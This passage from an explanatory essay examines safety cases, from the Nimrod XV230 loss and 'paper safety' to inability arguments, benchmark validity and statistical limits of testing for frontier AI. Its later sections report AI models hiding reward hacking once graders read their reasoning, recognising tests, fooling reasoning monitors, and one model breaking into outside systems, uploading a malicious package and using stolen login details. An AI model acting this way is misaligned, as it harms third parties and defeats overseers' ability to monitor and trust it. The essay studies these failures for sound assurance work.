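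The people involved were also short of time and money. *The Nimrod Review* describes an MOD logistics organisation whose main aim had become change, including cutting costs by 20% over five years. In 1998, a team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness had warned about low staffing and declining experience. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes a former senior officer who told the review that by 2004, people who wanted promotion had to be on top of their budget rather than airworthiness.

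BAE Systems did not accept all of this. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), it apologised "unreservedly" for failing to apply its own procedures properly, which is a lesser fault than hiding open hazards from a customer. Three weeks later its chairman dismissed the review's conclusions, according to the headline of *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009), a press release from Campaign Against Arms Trade, which opposes the company's business. Whether BAE Systems concealed the hazards or merely presented its work badly matters more for assigning blame than for explaining how the safety case passed, since a careful reader could have caught either.

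Haddon-Cave called the general problem "paper safety", a culture in which documents about safety displace safety itself. He listed a dozen faults in military safety cases. For example, the people writing them tended to argue that equipment was safe rather than look for ways it might not be, and auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance. A former railway inspector had similarly told the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Both inquiries followed accidents, so they don't show how common the problem was, but it clearly wasn't limited to the Nimrod.

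### Fallacies in three published safety cases

Reading the reports would probably have been enough to find the Nimrod's open hazards, but bad reasoning is harder to spot. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues tried to find out what kinds of bad reasoning occur in real safety cases. They found eight publicly available cases and chose three that a reader could follow without specialist knowledge.

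Two of the three safety cases came from Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic. One supported a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically, and the other was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering all of Eurocontrol's airspace. The third was an argument that engineers could build a safe store for radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. Two of the researchers each read the cases independently, then agreed on which of their objections were real fallacies. For the Eurocontrol cases, they read only the main argument diagrams, which took up nine pages for one case and two for the other.

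| Fallacy | Vertical separation | Waste store | Whole airspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallacious use of language | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Omission of key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Red herring | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallacy of composition | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 2 | 14 |

*Using the wrong reasons* means citing evidence that does not bear on the claim. The vertical separation case claimed that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crew's training was valid. It gave four premises, but in three of them it stated only that Eurocontrol had specified various parts of the training, which does not show that the specifications were good. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it cites the existence of a monitoring policy as evidence that its monitoring works.

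*Drawing the wrong conclusion* is the reverse mistake, in which the evidence supports something, but not what the author concludes. The supplier of the hospital assistant would make this mistake if it cited the accuracy of the assistant's answers about doses as proof that the assistant saves staff time. Staff might spend longer checking the answers than they would have spent looking up the doses.

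The two omissions in the waste case were milder. In one, the case claimed to have treated uncertainties pessimistically but gave no evidence of this. In the whole-airspace study, the reviewers found a *fallacy of composition*, inferring that a whole is safe because its parts are. The study argued region by region and did not consider what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region, so the airspace could be dangerous even if every region followed its rules.

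The reviewers raised one false alarm. One of them accused the waste case of *arguing from ignorance*, which is treating a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it, but they later agreed that the reasoning was sound. Under Greenwell and colleagues' definition, citing a sufficiently exhaustive search that found nothing doesn't count as this fallacy. An inability argument for an AI model relies on the same exception, so it requires adequate elicitation.

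Greenwell and colleagues then combined their findings with five existing catalogues of fallacies to produce a list of 33 for safety engineers. The entry closest to using a bad proxy is *oversimplification*, in which an author cites results from a model of a system without showing that the model matches the system. Haddon-Cave later complained of something similar in safety cases for old military aircraft, which covered the aircraft as designed but not the effects of ageing.

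The totals in the table are less informative than they look. Fifteen of the 16 "wrong reasons" were the same inference, repeated throughout the vertical separation case. Counting it once would reduce that case's total from 29 to 15. Only four of the 29 entries came from both reviewers, partly because one stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times. But each reviewer also found two examples of misleading language, and none of them matched. A second reviewer is therefore worth having, although Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) note in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that people conduct reviews by hand and that the expertise is expensive.

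Greenwell and colleagues concluded that the three cases supported their hypothesis that fallacies are "prevalent" in safety arguments. Three cases, chosen from eight because they were easy to follow, can't establish that. Their new list of fallacies includes both problems, as "Insufficient Sample Size" and "Unrepresentative Sample". The study does show that fallacies can get into serious published safety cases. It also shows that a bold claim isn't necessarily badly argued. Both reviewers found the waste case the most convincing of the three, even though its claim was that the clay would stay stable enough for ten million years.

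The researchers dropped "drawing the wrong conclusion" from their list of fallacies, although they had found three examples. They also omitted wishful thinking, because nobody is likely to write it down explicitly, and deliberate deception, because they assumed that safety arguments do not contain it. Yet the Nimrod's safety case had passed the year before, helped by the unwritten belief that the aircraft was safe anyway and, if Haddon-Cave was right, by deliberate non-disclosure. A list of fallacies helps a reader judge the written argument, but the reader also has to ask what its writers left out. More recent work, such as *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), collects defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them.

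### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Nobody has measured well whether safety cases do any good on balance. NASA paid for two studies of assurance cases, a broader category that includes arguments about security and other properties. In *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (2015), Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill described twelve examples from different fields and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. Their second study, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), examined effectiveness.

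*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, calls the 2017 report the main work on the subject. The report identifies seven claims that people make for the method, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and offer an efficient route to certification. But the evidence consisted of existing literature, very little of it systematic, and interviews in which people described their own experience. A study funded by the Health Foundation, a British charity, had also pointed to the lack of empirical evaluation. *Safety Cases* dismisses the success stories from large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

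All three work on safety cases at the University of York, so this is a frank assessment. They say better evidence is hard to get because companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no manager will pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. Most other safety activities also lack good evidence, so they would rather ask whether safety cases are better than alternatives such as detailed technical standards for each industry, since money spent on one can't be spent on the other.

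The interviews are particularly worrying because, as Habli and his co-authors acknowledge, producing safety cases gives engineers the impression that the cases are valuable even if they do no good. For example, an interviewer who visited the Nimrod team in the summer of 2005 might well have recorded its safety case as a success.

Tim Kelly, also of York and one of the founders of the modern method, answered the charge of paper safety before Haddon-Cave made it. As Haddon-Cave summarises it, Kelly's 2008 article "Are Safety Cases Working?" describes seven traps. Kelly thought the worst was treating the document, rather than a compelling argument, as the goal. Another is to claim in a diagram that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" while citing a hazard log that is much less tidy. He also warned that projects often have people who can write a safety case but nobody with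 the skill to challenge it. On this view, people who produce paper safety are not really using the method. Haddon-Cave largely agreed, calling safety cases "invaluable" but warning that they could become a "comfort blanket".

This defence is risky, because if every safety case that fails was by definition not done properly, no accident can ever count against safety cases. Kelly's version is better, because he published his traps before the Nimrod Review appeared, and anyone can check a safety case for them before an accident happens. But it leaves open how often people fall into them. If large, experienced organisations regularly do, that is a weakness of the method, just as a medicine that patients usually take wrongly is a worse medicine. Habli and his co-authors concede that real practice rarely fits the simplified picture in research papers. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases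 in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists further complaints about poor guidance on building arguments, difficulty in expressing uncertainty and, from the engineer Nancy Leveson, a tendency towards confirmation bias.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, writing them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renaming them "Risk Cases". He also endorsed advice from Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid that authors should argue that "the risks are controlled" and not that "the system is safe". An author who claims that the risks are controlled has to name them and say what controls each one, so an unresolved hazard leaves a visible gap in the argument. In his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, but Feakins and colleagues report that the MOD rejected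 risk cases.

Habli and his co-authors suggest that safety cases may help, when they do, because writing them makes engineers understand their own system better. That would be another reason to insist on in-house authors. If they are right, the RAF would have gained little from the Nimrod's safety case even if BAE Systems had done it well, because the people at Kinloss had no part in it.

### Are AI developers starting too late?

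Kelly and McDermid also advised that it is counterproductive to "reverse engineer" a safety case that should have been written while the system was in development. Those writing the Nimrod safety case had little choice, since the aircraft was decades old. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases mostly start after training, and warn that this could lead developers of new systems into paper safety unintentionally.

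Feakins and colleagues trace the late start to the papers that introduced safety cases to AI. Clymer and colleagues wrote that they "specifically focus on deployment decisions". Hilton and colleagues proposed separate safety cases for different stages, such as pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Feakins and colleagues object that the stages affect one another. They also read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture matter only for weak models, but think a careful organisation matters more as models become more capable and harder to understand.

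The best reason to start a safety case early is that its findings can still change the design. Under MOD guidance, project teams therefore begin a safety case in outline at the concept stage, when they have little technical data. A developer that discovers a hazard in a finished AI model can add safeguards, restrict access or retrain the model, but by then the developer will have spent a great deal of money and probably have a release date in mind.

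The AI papers do give some attention to development, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge. Clymer and colleagues noted that their framework could also help decide whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed steps throughout a system's life, and Hilton and colleagues mentioned some during development. The complaint is mostly that they said too little. Practice has also changed since then. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to require safety documentation during training would make at least part of the safety argument during development.

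The comparison with older industries is also somewhat unfair to AI. Feakins and colleagues criticise another group of AI researchers, Bowen and colleagues, for writing that under British military standards a developer need only confirm one compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) has comprehensive guidance on managing equipment throughout its life. That is a good description of the rules, but Haddon-Cave found military safety cases sitting on shelves, of no use to anyone trying to keep track of hazards. Comparing AI developers' practice with the MOD's rules therefore makes the developers look worse than a comparison with the MOD's practice would.

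A more serious difficulty is that, without a theory of how training produces a language model's behaviour, a safety argument based on the model's development relies on the same tests as the argument at release. Feakins and colleagues suggest documenting each attempt to reduce a risk and then deciding whether to accept the risk that remains. One of their examples is deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the method cut the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing unintended goals) from over 10% to under 1%. The decision to use it during development belongs in a safety case, but the researchers know that it worked only because they tested the models afterwards.

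This weakens the criticism without refuting it. A reviewer would still learn much more from a record of what a developer tried, what failed and which risks it chose to accept than from a table of final scores. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, would rather developers focus on gathering evidence than on writing safety cases, which he thinks harm people's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development. The two sides want much the same work done, and disagree mainly about whether writing it up as an argument for safety improves or distorts it.

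Developers can keep a safety case up to date after release without a theory of how language models work. In November 2004, a section of the same hot-air duct system ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this incident should have been a "wake up call". The safety case was still four months from completion, and someone only had to connect the rupture to H73, which was already on the list of hazards.

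## What can a test result show about an AI system's safety?

A developer that cannot say which design decisions make its model safe has to argue from tests. The simplest such argument, called an inability argument, is that the model is too weak to do the harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote one out for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They thought developers already relied on inability arguments, often without stating them, and wanted to make the reasoning visible. They also warned that some of the template's claims could prove false for a real model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* contains a shorter inability argument, with a similar warning that it may be neither sufficient nor sound.

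### From a low score to a harmless model

The template's worked example is a person without technical skills who uses an AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Testers give the model capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a practice system. They compare its score with that of a "Cybersecurity Apprentice", a more skilled kind of attacker. If the model scores below the apprentice, the developer can argue upwards from that score, but each step needs a bridging premise:

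| From | To | Bridging premise | How the premise could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model scored below the apprentice | It cannot do the challenges in this setup | The testers brought out the best it could do | The prompts or tools were poor, or the model underperformed on purpose |
| It cannot do the challenges in the setups tested | No attacker could get it to do them | The setups cover the ways an attacker would use it | An attacker builds an agent around the model, but the testers tried only conversation |
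| It cannot do the challenges | It cannot help a novice attack infrastructure | The challenges and the pass mark are good proxies for the real skill | The testers chose challenges that the model is bad at |
| It cannot help in this scenario | It poses no unacceptable risk of any conventional attack | The developer has tested the easiest dangerous scenarios | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
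| It poses no unacceptable risk of conventional attacks | It poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Novel kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk either | A novel attack does its harm before anyone can respond |

One false premise breaks the argument, however well the developer supports the others.

The premise about proxies is especially hard to satisfy. A model's failure on a challenge is evidence of harmlessness only if a real attacker would need the skill that the challenge tests. Failing an easy challenge is therefore more reassuring than failing a hard one. A model that can't find a known flaw in a short file probably can't find unknown flaws in a power company's software, but one that fails a professional contest might still be very useful to a novice. The pass mark matters too. Goemans and colleagues would ideally set it by giving people the same challenges in an experiment, but they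 acknowledge that volunteers may be less motivated than criminals.

The template also contains some premises that Goemans and colleagues deliberately leave without evidence. One is that every attack is either conventional or novel, which is true by definition. Another is that a misleadingly low score can come only from weak elicitation or from a model underperforming on purpose. That isn't true by definition, since a model might, for example, refuse a hacking challenge because of its safety training, although careful testers would probably notice.

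Feakins and colleagues object that a claim of "no risk" from novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The template calls for evidence that the developer monitors for new attacks, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and can take the model offline in an emergency. None of this evidence concerns what the model can do. At best, it supports the claim that the developer would notice a new kind of attack and stop it.

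In the accompanying text, Goemans and colleagues argue that nobody can test for unforeseen attacks, so developers should watch for them instead. They also name two defeaters, that harm could outpace the monitoring and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The objection to the diagram still holds, because writing in the missing argument would have shown the designers that it leads to a weaker claim than "no risk".

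### Do benchmarks measure what they name?

Psychologists face the proxy problem whenever they test something they can't observe directly, such as personality. They say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of construct validity in 445 language model benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a method of scoring them. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the benchmarks, which came from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

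Most of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested. For example, people disagree about what counts as harm, so they also disagree about how to define "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it did. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

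The choice of questions can also limit what a score shows. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied entirely on data that happened to be easy to get. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that keeps the arithmetic simple because students sit it without calculators. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

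These percentages describe academic benchmarks and may not hold for the tests AI companies use to look for dangerous capabilities. The reviewers' judgements were also somewhat subjective, and when two of them assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately often after allowing for chance. But about half the papers offered no evidence of validity, so a developer can't assume that a published benchmark measures what its name suggests.

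The effect of a benchmark flaw on a safety case depends on whether the developer cites a low score or a high score as evidence of safety. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, which can itself be difficult for a model. A model that knows the answer but gets the format wrong scores too low. This only makes the model look worse in a product comparison, but it makes the model look safer in an inability argument, where a low score is the evidence of safety. Memorised answers raise scores instead. On a test of dangerous capabilities, they would lead a developer to overrate the danger, but on a test of good behaviour they would make the model look safer than it is.

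### High scores that were supposed to be reassuring

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, examined the reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic claimed that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. He concluded that the reports mostly did not support those claims. Some of the models' test scores were high, and the companies usually didn't explain why the scores indicated safety.

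OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 nearly saturated one test and matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It did not explain how it knew that o3 had not reached that point, or what score would have changed its conclusion.

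Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently help people through the critical stages of making such weapons. It published scores on six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human scores. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for stricter safeguards and repeatedly observed that the model was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so a less capable model could still be dangerous too.

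The cybersecurity results had similar problems. OpenAI argued that its models could not do well enough on professional capture-the-flag challenges, but its Deep Research agent had solved 70% of them. Google DeepMind's scores were low enough to suggest that its models were safe, but neither company had said what score would be too high.

The companies may have had good reasons for their conclusions. Someone can answer written questions about biology without being able to grow a virus in a laboratory, so a high score on a written test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. But a company that makes this argument needs other evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. If the company would have taken a low score to show that the model was safe, and takes a high score to show only that the test was too easy, no result could count against its conclusion.

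### How hard did the testers try?

Stein-Perlman also thought companies were underestimating their models because of poor elicitation. In the most extreme example, other researchers raised the performance of Meta's model on one set of cybersecurity tests from 5% to 100% by eliciting its abilities better. Stein-Perlman agreed with Meta that the model was not dangerous, but the low scores had not shown this.

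A score can also change with the number of attempts testers allow. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, based on one attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow for several attempts, the result was about 0.72. The lower score is relevant to someone who has to rely on the model's first answer, and the higher one to someone who can try repeatedly and keep the best result. Hackers can usually do this because it is easy to tell whether a break-in has worked. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts on average, and the attempts are independent, a hacker who lets it try twenty times has about an 88% chance of at least one success.

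In another of Stein-Perlman's examples, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7 on part of a benchmark of AI research tasks. METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference in elicitation between the two organisations therefore changed the score for Sonnet 3.6 by ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models.

Stein-Perlman said he had cherry-picked these examples because companies published too little for a systematic analysis. They show how large the effect of elicitation can be, but not how often companies get it badly wrong.

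Goemans and colleagues proposed that testers keep improving the prompts, the tools and the model's training for the task until they see no more avoidable failures and further effort brings little gain. Independent reviewers would then read the records. How much of this is necessary depends on the attacker, since a novice won't retrain a model but a government might, perhaps using a private collection of software flaws that the testers have never seen. To allow for this, Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold low enough that a model can be somewhat better than its score without being dangerous. That would cover a modest error, but no sensible margin would cover the difference between a score of 5% and one of 100%.

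### What changed by 2026

More recent reports address several of these complaints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, defines its biological thresholds by what the model could help someone do. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches "CB-2" if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

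Anthropic therefore no longer claims that the model is unable to help with known weapons. For that risk it relies on safeguards in Fable 5.1, the version for general use, and limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. It now makes the inability argument only for the more demanding threshold. As models improve, developers will probably have to replace more inability arguments with arguments about safeguards, which need different evidence because a low score on a biology test doesn't show whether a filter blocks dangerous questions.

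Companies also publish more outside testing. Anthropic cites METR's findings to support its assessment of automated research, and the later system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has a section on METR's report about that model's capabilities, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on elicitation, independent testing and whether the model underperforms on purpose. Its assessment of whether people could lose control of the model includes a list of "key assumptions", which is the natural place to state bridging premises.

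A section on elicitation is an improvement on a table of unexplained scores, but it doesn't prove that the elicitation was good. Mahajan's criticism of Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 5 shows that a 2026 report can still draw a reassuring conclusion from results that seem to support the opposite one.

### Less talk of cheating, more cheating

Developers often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs of bad behaviour. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon warns about this practice in the case of reward hacking, where a model earns a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Google analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

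*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the report. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. Among the cases where the model used a hack, the share in which it did not mention the hack rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end.

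The last figure is the share of cheating that the model did not mention, not the rate at which it cheated. Suppose the model cheated 100 times at the start, and that cheating increased by the same 26% as the features associated with it. The model would then cheat 126 times over the same number of tasks at the end. It would have left about 11 cases unmentioned at the start and 46 at the end, a fourfold increase. A developer who measured cheating by how often the model wrote about it would have reported a 61% improvement.

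Google compared this run with a similar one in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the model in the first run probably stopped mentioning it because the grader could see its reasoning. The experiment was small and did not involve a production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

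A monitor that reads a model's reasoning also relies on the model being unable to disguise that reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for that ability did not yet exist. Someone writing a safety case at the time could have assumed that the model's reasoning was hard for it to control, and a reviewer would have found no test result that contradicted the assumption.

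### The incident that the search missed

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company had built the tests and stated in each prompt that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration error. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to reach a security company's database.

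Anthropic had found three incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did in each test. The transcripts came from tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. In September, Anthropic explained in a follow-up that the search had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first three findings were still valid, but it would have been a mistake to infer from them that there were no other incidents, because that assumed Anthropic had searched every relevant test.

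Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The second search is much better evidence that there were no more incidents. It found all four known incidents, which is a useful check, though Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search. The first scan could have missed an incident that left none of the expected signs. AI reviewers can also make mistakes. When Anthropic tested a different set of monitors that read the model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded them that the model was in a simulation. The reviewer in the large search did catch that incident.

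Another, simpler fault in the tests was that the model was described as isolated when it was not. Anyone who repeated that description would have misstated the evidence before inferring anything from it. An auditor therefore has to check how a test ran as well as what it was designed to do.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this serious either. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise in which the model saw mixed evidence about whether the setting was real and could not solve the task within its intended limits. It has since added one but expects that other gaps in its testing remain.

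### Models that notice the test

In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic's evidence was that Claude had often written this in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

Further experiments gave Anthropic reason to doubt what Mythos 5 wrote. Anthropic edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted the model from various points. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often wrote that it might do harm, but it behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the earlier context, were also much more likely to identify the systems as real. Anthropic concluded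 that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

These experiments bear on evaluation awareness, the problem METR had raised in March. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models of the time could deliberately underperform on a test. Recognising a test is a first step towards doing so, and recent models often seem to recognise tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator examine transcripts of the model's behavioural tests using interpretability tools, which show something of a model's internal state. A judge then scored the transcripts. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the judge found that in 43% of them the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a concrete choice. The figures for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%,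 35% and 32%.

These figures do not show how much better or worse the model behaved because it recognised the test. Anthropic offers little or no estimate of this, as cheema complains, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the other results. A model that recognises a test may behave better, as METR feared. But it might also behave worse because it thinks its actions will have no real consequences, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

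The same ambiguity affected Anthropic's test of whether newer models would repeat the incident. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so they might behave better on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had also said that it was in a simulation, and it largely carried on as the evidence against that grew stronger.

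Testers could estimate the effect that cheema wants measured by editing the evidence and restarting the model, as Anthropic did with the incident transcripts. They could make the same situation look more or less like a test and compare what the model does. That would support a firmer claim than counting how often the model notices it is being tested, though even the most realistic version would still be a test.

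## How much confidence can the evidence carry in numbers?

Even when testers choose realistic questions, try hard and grade correctly, finding no failures rules out only failure rates above a certain level. Statisticians can calculate that level, and it is often higher than readers would guess.

### What 300 clean answers rule out

Suppose the hospital's assistant has the same probability, p, of giving a dangerous answer each time someone asks it about a dose. The chance that it answers one test question safely is 1 − p, and the chance that it answers n independent questions safely is (1 − p)^n. If p were 5%, a run of 300 safe answers would be almost impossible, so such a run is strong evidence that p is lower. If p were 0.1%, the run would happen about three times in four, so it hardly counts against that rate. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean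 run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

They call this value the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Unless n is small, it is very close to 3/n.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | about one in a million | 1 |

The assistant may never give a dangerous answer. But if a national health service used it a million times a day, 300 clean answers in testing would not rule out 10,000 dangerous ones a day. The charity's 10,000 tests of its donor-records agent, which sounded thorough, would not rule out 300 leaks a day at the same volume.

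The 95% means that a supplier who always calculated the limit this way would set it too low at most one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this assistant fails less than 1% of the time, because that probability also depends on what the reviewer had reason to believe before the test. For a reviewer with no strong opinion beforehand, the probability is close to 95%, but one who knows that similar assistants often get doses wrong should be less reassured.

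Three million trials is feasible for software that can answer thousands of questions at once, but making the trials useful as evidence is harder. If the supplier wrote 30 questions and reworded each one ten times, and the wording made no difference to the answers, then n is really 30 and the limit rises to about 10%. Nobody can read three million answers, so the supplier would need another AI model to grade them. A grader that recognises only half of the dangerous answers doubles the limit. If the grader never recognises one kind of mistake, no number of trials can show how often the model makes it. The formula also requires the test questions to resemble real ones, and it does not apply to an attacker, who looks for inputs that make the model fail instead of drawing them at random.

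### Miles without a death

Developers of self-driving cars met this problem early. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were at least that safe. The answer is 3 divided by the human death rate, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

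According to Fortune (2016), no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time, and Paddock said that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety. Ten million miles without a death would still be consistent with a death rate 27 times that of human drivers.

The test is also hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a one-in-20 chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so a developer can expect to pass only if its car is much safer than a human driver. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

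Evidence accumulates faster for more common harms. Fortune's figures for 2013 include 2.29 million injuries on American roads, about 70 times the number of deaths, so the same calculation for injuries gives only about 4 million miles. A developer can therefore learn fairly quickly whether its cars injure people less often, but concluding that they also kill people less often requires a further inference, since deaths may have different causes.

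Driverless mileage has since grown. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, announced in July 2025 that its cars had covered 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and its fleet has expanded since. Totals of that size begin to provide some evidence about deaths. But Waymo could accumulate those miles only by putting its cars on public roads, which is the difficulty Kalra and Paddock described when they concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

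### The limit for aircraft software

Aircraft software must meet much stricter requirements. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) cite a requirement that certain safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this at 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine.

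Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* gives a rule for someone who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability. If the system has run for some time without failing, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. A year without failure is therefore modest evidence that the system will get through a second year, and almost no evidence that it will get through the next thousand.

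They also considered whether other evidence, such as good development practice or a model of the system's structure, could make up the difference. Combining such evidence helped, but not enough, and they concluded that nobody yet had a way to validate software to that standard. A program might still fail less than once in a billion hours without anyone being able to prove it.

Butler and Finelli, of NASA, reached a similar conclusion in the same year. One popular proposal was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority's output, so that the system would fail only if most versions failed together. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, the chance that two fail in the same hour is tiny. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, so their programs may fail on the same inputs. Butler and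 Finelli pointed out that engineers would have to establish independence by testing, which would take as long as testing the whole system and be just as impractical.

AI developers seldom promise a failure rate as precise as one in a billion hours. But catastrophes must also be extremely rare, and developers can't run millions of trials to measure how often one happens. They have to combine several arguments instead, which raises the same question of whether those arguments are independent.

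### How doubts add up

The last section's argument from a low cybersecurity score to "no unacceptable cyber risk" fails if any of its five bridging premises is false. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each premise and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

If a reviewer is 90% sure of each of five premises, the chance that all five are true is about 59% if the premises are independent. If the reviewer doesn't know how the doubts are related, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 50% if no two premises are ever false together, because the five 10% doubts then add up, and 90% if all five are false in the same situations. To be 90% sure of the whole argument however the doubts are related, the reviewer needs to be 98% sure of each premise.

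These figures apply to the argument, not to its conclusion. The conclusion can be true even if the argument fails, as METR thought was the case with Opus 4.6.

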